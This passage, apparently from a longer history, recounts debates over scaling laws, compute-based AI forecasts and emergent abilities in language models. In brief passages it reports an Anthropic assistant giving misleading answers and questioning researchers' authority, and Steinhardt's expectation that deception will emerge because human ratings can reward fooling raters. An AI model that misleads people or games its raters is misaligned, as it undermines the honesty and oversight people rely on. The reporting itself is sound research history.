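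He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that simple scaling would achieve them with 100,000 to a million times more compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips might reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within ten years. He thought a system that good could do a lot of customer service and research assistance, but probably not most human work.

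Finnveden's procedure depends on what he called his crucial assumption, that loss is a good proxy for performance on other tasks. This assumption would fail if a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text had the same loss but systematically different test scores. He was happy to accept it because errors on single benchmarks should mostly cancel out in the average.

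That is reasonable for an average, and he was open about the exceptions. He attributed the jumps in arithmetic and unscrambling to the narrowness of those tasks, because a model that learns how to do a narrow task can then do it reliably. Such jumps will matter less if the most valuable uses of AI need a wide range of skills. After doing the exercise, he thought it less likely that scaling alone would greatly surprise him. But this reasoning offers little reassurance about a narrow ability that is harmful by itself.

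An NLP researcher who read the forecast doubted that top benchmark scores meant much. On many language benchmarks, human annotators disagree because the questions are ambiguous or the instructions are vague. A model can match the human score by giving any plausible answer to the doubtful questions, without grasping why a careful person would choose one over another. Finnveden replied that he was more interested in when models would outperform people at most tasks than in whether someone could still find questions the models failed.

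Finnveden (2023) later collected the post with two follow-ups, in which he compared the forecast with the results of Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports a back-test of a similar method. The method used compute to predict the aggregate score moderately well, and predicted scores on individual tasks less well but still better than chance.

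### Dating transformative AI from compute

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in a draft report that circulated in 2020 how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. Transformative AI meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her central model, as Finnveden summarised it, multiplies several estimates together.

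Cotra estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, multiplied that by ten because artificial networks would probably be less efficient, and converted the result into a number of parameters. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size would need. Finally, she allowed for what she called the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For GPT-3 this is one token, which a person processes in about a quarter of a second. It could be 100,000 times longer for a task whose results take days to show, and training would then need about 100,000 times as much compute.

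Cotra combined this with falling hardware prices (she expected a tenfold drop every eight or nine years) to get a probability for each year, with a median of around 2050. The ranges were very wide. Her 80% interval for the number of parameters ran from 3 × 10¹¹, not much bigger than GPT-3, to 10¹⁸, about three million times more.

Scaling laws are used in this calculation only to estimate how much data a network of a certain size needs. They don't predict what the network will be able to do. That prediction comes from the comparison with the brain, along with an assumption that a network of about the right size, properly trained, will match a person. The report therefore didn't depend on inferring abilities from a loss curve, but it also gave no way to predict which abilities would come first.

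Finnveden noticed that his benchmark curves neared their maximum at about Cotra's median parameter count, and took this as some evidence that her median was roughly right. It can't be strong evidence, because both figures were so uncertain, and he wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

### nostalgebraist's doubts

The blogger nostalgebraist, who worked on language processing and had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, thought people were reading too much into GPT-3's results. In the post *GPT-3*, nostalgebraist (2020) complained that OpenAI had often plotted performance against model size but hardly ever against the number of worked examples in the prompt. In one of the few plots that did so, SuperGLUE scores rose with the first example and then stayed almost flat, which looked odd for a model that was supposed to be learning from the examples.

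The arithmetic results puzzled him more. OpenAI had given the model 50 solved problems before each new one. He thought a model that can add shouldn't need 50 examples to identify the task as addition, and he couldn't see how the fiftieth helped after the first forty-nine. He later withdrew some of the review, including the claim that the paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable, and accepted that it was worth finding out what happens at such a scale even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". He stood by most of his criticism of the few-shot results.

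In a longer draft from 2021, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist broke the argument of people like Gwern into four steps. He accepted the first three, which were that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss, that the loss may keep falling until only true randomness is left, and that a model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities. He doubted the fourth, that each feasible step down in loss makes models noticeably smarter. The abilities people care about might appear only with the last small reductions in loss, which could take a hundred more orders of magnitude of compute to reach, and the loss curve did not rule this out.

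The evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist questioned how anyone knew this. A model's score on a prompted task depends on whether it can do the task and whether it identifies the task from the prompt. Larger models get better at both, but people usually attribute the whole improvement to the first. In one set of experiments, a writer called janus found that when GPT-3 scored badly on French translation without examples, it often had not attempted a translation. The examples helped mostly by making the request clear. On many of its tasks, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its scores suggested or most of its extra size had added very little, and prompting could not show which was true.

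He attributed the gradual progress he saw to the way training loss works. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss at that position by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards small improvements in a model's weakest subjects, so a model should improve at everything together as it grows instead of mastering one skill at a time. He thought it was very hard to find an ability that appeared suddenly with scale, and GPT-3's arithmetic was the only case he knew of.

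To test this, nostalgebraist looked again at a claim in OpenAI's second scaling paper that small models answered "George Washington" whichever US president they were asked about, and that only models with about 3 billion parameters understood the order. He gave the four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, a dated list of all the presidents and recorded the probability each model gave each next name. The smaller models rarely ranked the right name first, but it was often among their ten most likely guesses. His test showed gradual improvement where OpenAI's had seemed to show a distinct stage of learning.

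By the time he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it, and one of the notes he added counts against his argument. The organisers of BIG-bench had shown preliminary results in a livestream that May. Performance improved smoothly on two of their example tasks but rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters on two others. His argument from the loss function holds only if a model can improve at a task gradually. If a task needs a procedure that is useless until it is nearly complete, the model may not improve for a long time.

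janus replied with another reason to expect jumps. Many tasks require a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each of 100 tokens acceptably right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time. nostalgebraist thought this might explain arithmetic. But ordinary writing is also a long run of steps, he pointed out, and its quality had improved smoothly, so the effect should be large only while a model's reliability is passing through a certain range.

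janus also gave an example of how much the wording of a prompt matters. GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% when the prompt looked like documentation for a piece of Python code and included no examples. Anyone drawing a curve for "sorting" would have had to pick one of these numbers.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Cotra on steady progress

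In September 2021 Christiano and Cotra debated the pace of AI progress in a text chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about AI since long before deep learning. The institute published the transcripts late that year. Kaplan and colleagues had thanked both Christiano and Cotra for discussions and comments on their drafts. Much of the debate was about economic growth and the evolution of the human brain, but they also debated whether steady progress on a measurable quantity tells you when a particular ability will arrive, a question that bears directly on scaling laws.

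Christiano thought you could often measure the ability itself. He argued that AI systems improve gradually at almost any task you can define, whether you look at the quality of their work or at how long they take. He expected this to hold even for the task that worried Yudkowsky most, improving AI without human help. In his view, big surprises tend to come in fields where few people have been working. As money and talent arrive, people find the easy gains early and the rest come in small steps. Deep learning already looked to him like an industry scaling up in an increasingly predictable way, because more and more new ideas improved results only about as much as a modest increase in model size would. A lab that missed one could get the same improvement by using more compute. GPT-3's makers had spent about a hundred times as much on it as on GPT-2, so he didn't see its large improvement as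 a break in the trend.

Yudkowsky asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such number would capture the change in kind that many people felt they had seen. It seemed to him that a whole range of things had "clicked" at once. He was willing to grant that some underlying quantity had risen smoothly, since someone can nearly always find one afterwards, but he objected that the consequences need not rise smoothly with it. In a nuclear pile, for example, each fission releases neutrons that can set off more fissions. If each fission leads to 0.999 more on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size over 10,000 generations. Raising that average by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the reaction grow about 22,000-fold over the same period.

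His other main example was humans and chimpanzees, whose brains share most of their machinery, though only humans build nuclear plants. The abilities that humans evolved for chipping stone and outwitting one another also worked on problems their ancestors had never faced. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for that kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so they should find the useful intermediate versions that evolution skipped.

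Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about Go, where there was a record to check. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year (a stone is a step on the scale of amateur strength) from 1980 until 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen to measure in stones with hindsight, to make the jump look small. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before the jump. But as he worked through the figures, he raised his estimate of DeepMind's lead over the trend from about five years to about ten. So a forecaster with three decades of data on exactly the right ability would still have been wrong by about a decade. Christiano argued that little money had gone into Go before DeepMind, and that this would not be true of AI in general.

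Yudkowsky and Christiano each conceded something. Yudkowsky told another researcher, Richard Ngo, that GPT-3's broad but shallow abilities were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, one of the senior researchers behind the scaling laws. Yudkowsky thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. Christiano said a ten-year lead in Go was much bigger than a five-year one. Cotra suggested that the two disagreed less about the technology than they supposed, since Yudkowsky had accepted that the step from below human level to above it might take a couple of years. She thought much of the dispute was about how much the systems before that point would matter.

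A commenter on the published exchange thought trend lines explained very little, and that saying progress happened because the trend continued was no explanation. GPT-3 had shown abilities that nobody predicted and that its score on a standard text-prediction test didn't measure.

The loss curves fit both views, so they can't settle the argument. Christiano's argument is strong for abilities that people in well-funded fields have defined and measured for years. For an ability that nobody has thought to test, there is no curve to extend, and here Yudkowsky was right that a smooth loss curve is no reassurance. But he couldn't say at what loss anything would happen either. Christiano pressed him for predictions that someone could check within the next few years and got very few.

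### What the labs did with the curves

OpenAI had committed to scale before it had the scaling laws. Its 2018 Charter stated that it had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, one reason it gave was that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The scaling laws let it estimate the loss a model would reach on a given budget, and check the actual loss against the forecast during training. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this removes much of the risk from the investment.

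A smooth scaling curve removes the risk that a larger model's loss will be worse than expected. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test whether a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt would also improve with scale, which was still only a hypothesis.

Gwern, an outside observer, described OpenAI as a start-up betting that it knew an important truth others had missed. He estimated that a trillion-parameter model would cost $10 million to $100 million, a lot for a university department but very little for a government. He thought DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers would have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time and would spend heavily on making a part bigger only once they knew it worked. He judged Google Brain too practical for such speculation, and thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course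 because of GPT-3.

He was soon wrong on that last point, as DeepMind published Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in December 2021. In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues presented language models as a step towards systems that can communicate intelligently by drawing on the written record of human knowledge, and named developing safe AI as a central motivation. Gwern also asks in his essay whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards far larger systems trained on text, images and video. He has since added the answer "Roughly, yes" in a note dated October 2025.

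Tamkin and colleagues reported that participants at the 2020 workshop also discussed competition, and guessed that a developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. Participants widely agreed that the leading developer should use that time to set responsible norms for everyone else. This gave safety-minded labs a reason to stay ahead, though each lab that tried to do so also shortened the others' lead.

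A group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. They included Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and they planned the company around the curves they had measured. In its early public statements, Anthropic described large general models as useful but unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, and said it would work on those faults. That December, Askell, Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's first large study of a language assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They compared methods for making models helpful and honest at sizes up to 52 billion parameters to see how the effects of each method changed with scale. They found, for example, that a simple prompt telling the model how to behave helped larger models more.

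Anthropic gave its fullest explanation two years after it was founded, in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The essay recalls that several of the company's founders had shown in 2019 that AI systems became predictably smarter when they were made larger and trained on more data, and that this was part of the case for building GPT-3. It also argues that safety researchers need access to the largest models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on capable models, and large models can differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. Anthropic acknowledged that a company doing this research has to build the kind of system it is worried about and may speed up its competitors.

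The 2023 document uses predictability to explain why the founders were confident in scaling, and unpredictability to explain why they must study the results at full size. These claims are consistent if the first is about loss and general ability and the second is about particular behaviours. Kaplan and colleagues had made both points in January 2020, so the company didn't invent the second one later to justify itself. It is harder to know how much each point influenced the founders in 2021, when they were also raising money, because their early statements are short and the company had large models to sell by the time it gave the longer account.

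## Anthropic's 2022 paper on predictability and surprise

Anthropic had made both points at greater length a year before "Core Views on AI Safety", in a paper that Ganguli and colleagues released on 15 February 2022. The paper was for policymakers, funders and academics as well as engineers. Its authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and others who had measured the smooth scaling curves.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* argued that these models have a "paradoxical combination" of properties. Developers can forecast how much the loss will fall when they spend more on training, but not which particular things the model will be able to do, what people will ask of it, or what it will answer. According to the paper, the predictability was driving companies to build such models quickly, while the unpredictability made the consequences hard to foresee. Its contribution was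 to combine these points, none of which it presented as new, and draw conclusions for policy.

### Four features of large models

Ganguli and colleagues used "smooth general scaling" to mean the link between compute and loss combined with the link between loss and average performance. They described the correlation between loss and task performance as loose in their introduction and as good a few pages later. They added that the tasks people usually measure may not be the only important ones.

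Abrupt specific scaling means that performance on one task can stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that this can happen because one task is "a tiny slice" of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly without visibly changing the loss.

The paper's comparison with daily weather and seasonal averages is only partly right. Hot and cold days cancel out over a season, and an extreme temperature has usually passed by the next week. A jump in a model's addition score persists, since the same model will score about the same if someone tests it again. The comparison also doesn't explain when or why performance on a given task jumps, which the paper acknowledges is unclear.

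Open-ended inputs make it hard to know what a model can do even after training. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, trained GPT-3 further on fantasy role-play. But players found they could steer the game to any subject, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

Open-ended outputs add to the difficulty, because a developer who knows the input still can't be sure of the answer. The researchers asked Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant to tell them something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems and got several of the facts wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority.

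### Three jumps in test scores

Three-digit addition is the clearest of the paper's three examples of abrupt scaling. Brown and colleagues had tested each GPT-3 model on 2,000 random sums, with 50 solved sums in the prompt. The table shows their results for two-digit and three-digit addition.

| Parameters | Two-digit sums right | Three-digit sums right | Three-digit sums right, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
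| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 3 |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 9 |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 1,608 |

On an ordinary chart, the first six scores on three-digit sums lie along the bottom and the last rises sharply, a shape Ganguli and colleagues called a "hockey stick". Memorisation explains very little of the final score. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 test sums and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also suggested that it was calculating its answers.

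The counts in the last column show that right answers rose from 3 to 18 before the jump, a change too small to see on the chart. (Some of those 18 could have been among the 17 sums in the training text.) Two-digit addition also improved sharply one model earlier, at 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3 itself got about a quarter of four-digit sums right and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Someone who had seen the 13-billion-parameter model get half its two-digit sums right could reasonably have guessed that larger models would manage longer sums, though not how large they would need to be. Part of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which gives no credit unless every digit is right.

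The second example is MMLU. Every model in the Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than guessing, and Gopher itself, with 280 billion, scored 60%. This is weaker evidence of a jump, because DeepMind's next-largest model had only 7.1 billion parameters, and the chart would look the same if the score had climbed steadily across that fortyfold gap. Rae and colleagues found a similar pattern on RACE-h, a reading test for secondary-school pupils, where the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6% and Gopher 71.6%. Any threshold stated in parameters would also have soon been out of date, because Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues described the following month, beat Gopher on MMLU with a quarter of its parameters.

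Gopher's MMLU score was less surprising to people who followed progress over time. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters expected, on average, a best MMLU score of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% a year later. Gopher reached its score about a year earlier than a straight line between those forecasts would predict. That error is substantial, but much smaller than the error of assuming that a larger Gopher would score about the same as the small ones.

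In the third example, from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues asked Google models to write short Python functions. They generated 80 programs for each problem and ran them against three test cases. Ganguli and colleagues reported that the share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% when model size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters (Austin and colleagues give 137 billion). The previous, roughly hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains.

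Austin and colleagues had also scored the same programs by the share of problems for which at least one of the 80 attempts worked. That share rose in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of model size, to about 60% for the largest model. So whether progress looked sudden depended on whether they measured reliability or the ability to succeed at least once. The second measure is more useful for someone who can check each attempt automatically, as a person trying to build a working exploit often can.

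The jump in reliability was probably real, but the wording of the problems mattered just as much. On a set of 100 problems, the share of working programs was 4.5% at 8 billion parameters, 8% at 68 billion and 21% at 137 billion. When the researchers clarified the wording and corrected faulty test cases, the largest model's share rose to 32%. That gain was bigger than the rise from 6% to 13% that Ganguli and colleagues had reported.

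Addition is therefore the only one of the three examples in which scores went from almost nothing to mastery with a model of intermediate size in between. None of the examples tests whether someone could have predicted the result from smaller models, and for that reason Christiano later criticised the paper's case for unpredictability as speculative. Other researchers soon treated the point as settled. Google's survey *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* cites the paper as evidence that performance on certain tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time".

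Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". They called this anecdotal and published no count. Even a low rate would matter to a company tracking many abilities. If 5% of abilities arrived in jumps, a company tracking 200 could expect about ten jumps.

### Anthropic's own experiments

Ganguli and colleagues wanted to show that a model might have a harmful ability nobody had looked for. They chose the task of predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which they thought nobody should give to a language model. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to score this risk. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and whether they reoffended, and found the scores inaccurate and racially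 biased. Other researchers later found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice were similarly inaccurate and biased when given only a short description of each defendant.

The researchers gave Anthropic's models the same descriptions, which listed each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The prompt also contained 50 other cases with the correct answers. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They ran the experiment twice, with and without the defendant's race.

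Accuracy increased with model size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Mentioning race in the prompt did not significantly change accuracy, but it affected which people the model got wrong. A false positive is someone predicted to reoffend who did not. For COMPAS, the false-positive rate among Black defendants was 1.92 times the rate among white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 without race in the prompt and 2.21 with it.

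With race in the prompt, the language model treated the two groups less equally than COMPAS did, although it wrongly flagged fewer people in both. Its false positive rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, against 45% and 24% for COMPAS. The model's two rates imply a ratio nearer 2.4 than the published 2.21. When the researchers instead compared accuracy for the two groups, another measure of fairness, they saw no clear trend with model size. They warned that no algorithm can treat groups equally on every such measure, and that data of this kind contain many errors.

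In the toxicity experiment, the researchers took 1,000 short passages from the internet, half of them toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), and had models of various sizes write 25 continuations of each. An automatic detector scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. After allowing for the toxicity of the original passage, they found that toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with model size. They didn't know whether readers would notice a difference of that size, and said such detectors can be biased against some minority groups.

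Anthropic's researchers also cited the Gopher study as having found a very similar trend, but that study's results were more limited. Larger models were more toxic when the prompt was toxic, though the effect levelled off near 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not increase with size. Rae and colleagues, who ran the study, thought larger models were simply better at matching the toxicity of the prompt. Half of Anthropic's passages were toxic, so the same effect could account for at least part of its result.

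The third experiment, in an appendix, tested a useful ability, predicting how people would rate films. The researchers used a well-known collection of a million ratings, on a scale of one to five, from about 6,000 people. They gave a model a person's age, gender, occupation and ratings of other films, and asked how that person would rate a new one. The prediction was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Random guesses had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.91 points, compared with 1.06 for the smallest model and 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82.

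The models' error fell smoothly as they grew, and at some size they began to do better than simply predicting the average for everyone. Smooth improvement can therefore still take a model past the point where it becomes useful. Ganguli and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best system, about 15,000 times as many as their 52-billion-parameter model. An extrapolation that long is little more than a guess, but it was enough to advise a company against building a recommendation service with a language model.

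### Surprise without a jump

None of the harms in these experiments appeared suddenly. In the recidivism experiment, accuracy rose gradually, and the racial disparity grew smoothly from about 12 billion parameters upwards. Ganguli and colleagues nevertheless wrote of "such abrupt emergence" when they introduced that experiment, which confuses sudden change with unexpected ability. The result was surprising because a general language model could do the task nearly as well as a commercial product, and nobody would have known this without thinking to test it.

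An ability can be surprising because it appears abruptly, or because no one was looking for it. A developer can reduce the first kind of surprise by training models at more closely spaced sizes, or by finding a measure that improves earlier. Neither would have revealed that a model could be used to predict recidivism, because someone first had to give it a description of a defendant. To find abilities that no one is looking for, the developer has to search widely, with people who know about many different fields and can imagine how others might use the model.

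*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between predicting which abilities a model of a given size will have and predicting all the abilities language models could ever develop, which may be unlimited in number.

Ganguli distinguished the two problems in *Quanta Magazine* (2023), saying that researchers could not tell in which applications a capacity for harm would arise, "either smoothly or unpredictably". Some abilities are difficult to track even once noticed. Anthropic published more than 3,000 imitation poems by one of its models, and the researchers found some of them quite impressive, but they had no official way to score the poems, so they could not plot a performance curve.

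The paper therefore makes a stronger case for the limits of testing than for sudden jumps. This is a problem for the continuity premise, because even if every ability grew gradually, a lab could miss a dangerous one for several generations of models and might first measure it when it was already well developed.

### Why predictability speeds up building

Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. In most speculative research, an institution spends an open-ended amount for an uncertain result, but a scaling law lets it estimate the cost of reaching a given loss. If something it can sell improves smoothly with loss, it can also estimate the return. These estimates make the spending much easier to justify inside a large organisation.

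"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" lists other ways developers use scaling curves. If a large model does worse than the curve predicts, engineers know to look for bugs. If a new method helps small models but makes no difference to large ones, the company can stop working on it and spend the time on scaling. Researchers can also express an improvement as an equivalent increase in size. A new design that helps only as much as 10% more parameters may not be worth developing, since the company could train a model 10% larger instead.

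Companies can often tolerate the unpredictability because their revenue depends on a model's average performance across many uses. A search company only needs to know that a new model will improve enough queries, not which ones. But a safety reviewer has to know whether the model can do a few particular things, and tests on a smaller model can't rule out an ability that appears only in the larger one. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that developers would have strong incentives to release models without fully knowing what they could do.

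"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also mentions scientific curiosity and prestige as motives, and points to the models that followed GPT-3. By January 2022, organisations in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain had announced nine more language models with between 137 and 530 billion parameters, most of them in a burst that began about a year after GPT-3. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show how much of the rush was due to scaling laws. GPT-3's results would have attracted imitators even without them, and the paper credits impressive outputs as well as predictability.

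Universities had meanwhile fallen behind. The largest language models that anyone could freely download had 6 to 20 billion parameters, and academics could use some of the bigger ones only through a company's paid service. This seriously hampered the study of jumps in ability, because GPT-3's three-digit addition had barely begun to improve at the freely available sizes. The people with the best access to the surprising behaviour worked for companies, including Anthropic, that had reasons to release the models.

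### The proposed remedies

The paper ends with five proposals, which Ganguli and colleagues repeated in a two-page memo for policymakers that September.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" recommended that governments provide computing for academics, perhaps through national research clouds. It noted that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion, so science budgets had room for much larger models. It also recommended that companies do more red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave before its release, and publish their methods. Finally, it recommended that funders pay for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for new abilities instead of scoring known ones.

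They also called for a systematic study of how often abrupt jumps happen, in what kinds of task, and whether anything gives advance warning of them, and suggested examining the computations inside a model as one approach. Their proposals for governance experiments included company directors who represent civil society, outside bodies that can publicly criticise a release, and government monitoring of what deployed systems can do. They expected some voluntary practices to become law later.

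Red teaming and tests for dangerous abilities are the most widely adopted, and by 2026 the leading companies routinely did both before a major release. Some governments also monitor AI, for example through the UK's AI Security Institute. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including adversarial testing of the most capable ones. Anthropic tried a version of the governance idea by giving a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect some of its directors.

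The other two proposals have made less progress. The United States opened a pilot of a national AI research resource in January 2024, but academics still have far less computing power than the companies. Research on jumps in capability has grown, but developers still have no dependable warning of them, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview shows.

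## The 2022 reports of emergent abilities

Four months after Ganguli and colleagues called for a systematic study of abrupt jumps, Jason Wei and fifteen colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, published a survey of dozens of examples. They called these "emergent abilities", the name most people now use. The word "emergent" came from physics through Steinhardt's blog posts and gained additional meaning in the process.

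### From physics to language models

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, argued that knowing the fundamental laws that govern all matter is not enough to work out how large, complicated things behave. He wrote that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that explaining them takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

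One of Anderson's examples was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips, so it keeps a permanent left- or right-handed form. Ammonia and sugar differ in kind, but the molecules between them show that the change is gradual. Anderson described transitions as mathematically sharp only in the limit of very large systems, so his argument that "more is different" did not require the difference to appear suddenly.

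Steinhardt brought the idea to machine learning in 2021. A Stanford report had used "emergence" for behaviour that developers induce without explicitly building it in, but he preferred to use the word for qualitative changes that come from varying a quantity. Besides hacking, he expected deception to emerge, because developers increasingly trained models on human ratings, which can reward a model for fooling the raters.

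In January 2022 he went further in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, using "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" for a sharp one. One of his examples of a sharp change was uranium, which starts a chain reaction once enough of it is packed together. He described the growth of specialisation as more continuous.

Steinhardt listed four such changes in AI. By his dating, cheap storage made it practical to learn from data in about 1995, and faster hardware made deep networks practical in about 2015. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed few-shot learning in about 2020. The fourth change, in about 2021, was "grokking", in which a small network gets every training example right after 1,000 steps but fails on new ones until about 100,000 steps, when its test accuracy suddenly climbs. He concluded that trends were breaking increasingly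 often. Extending that pattern predicts more breaks, so people who forecast only by extending trends should expect to be wrong.

Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for that. Steinhardt conceded that his list probably suffered from selection and recency effects, though he offered to bet on more transitions. A reader complained that all his evidence came from the empirical approach he was criticising. Steinhardt replied that machine learning researchers gave philosophical argument about 5% of the weight when making predictions, and that he wanted it closer to half.

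### The definition and its "thus"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* starts from Steinhardt's general definition of emergence and adds a narrower one for language models, under which an ability is emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is ...". According to the abstract, it follows that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models".

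Read literally, the definition covers nearly everything a language model can do, because a small enough model can do almost nothing. In practice, the survey team looked for tasks on which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and were well above chance at larger scales. They called this pattern a phase transition, so sharpness, which Steinhardt had treated separately, became part of the meaning of "emergent".

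For a curve of that shape, the conclusion is true almost by definition, because extending a flat line gives a flat line. The ability might still have been foreseeable in other ways. Partial success on an easier version of a task can be a hint, as it was with GPT-3's two-digit sums. Once one company's model has an ability, other companies can guess roughly when theirs will. The survey team also found that the probability of the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were flat, although they could not use this to predict where the scores would rise. Their evidence supports the cautious version of the claim, with the word "simply" in it, but not the statement in their introduction that such tasks cannot be predicted ahead of time.

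In a review of emergence across the sciences, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its parts lack. Unpredictability and discontinuity often accompany such properties, but he writes that nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt later proposed a way to anticipate emergent abilities without extrapolating a curve. He argued that if a capability would help a model reach a lower training loss, it will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. Developers can use this principle to decide which capabilities to look for, but not to predict when they will appear.

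### The survey's examples

The survey's main table lists abilities, each with the smallest model known to have it. The selection below is in order of training compute (10²³ FLOPs is about 1,160 PF-days). LaMDA and PaLM are Google model families, and FLAN is a version of LaMDA that Google trained further on instructions.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, writing out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
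| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from chain-of-thought prompts on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from training on instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
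| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its designers chose questions that GPT-3 models failed, and no GPT-3 model beat chance. Small Gopher models also failed to beat chance, but the largest scored more than 20 points above chance. On MMLU, the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

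More than half the entries in the full table are techniques rather than tasks. In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples include the intermediate steps as well as the answers. With LaMDA, this beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ training FLOPs. Training on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 10²³ FLOPs. A developer who tried either technique on a small model would have had good reason to drop it. Techniques also make it harder to tell whether a model lacks an ability. The survey lists GPT-3 as capable of step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, based on a paper from 2022, two years after OpenAI trained the model.

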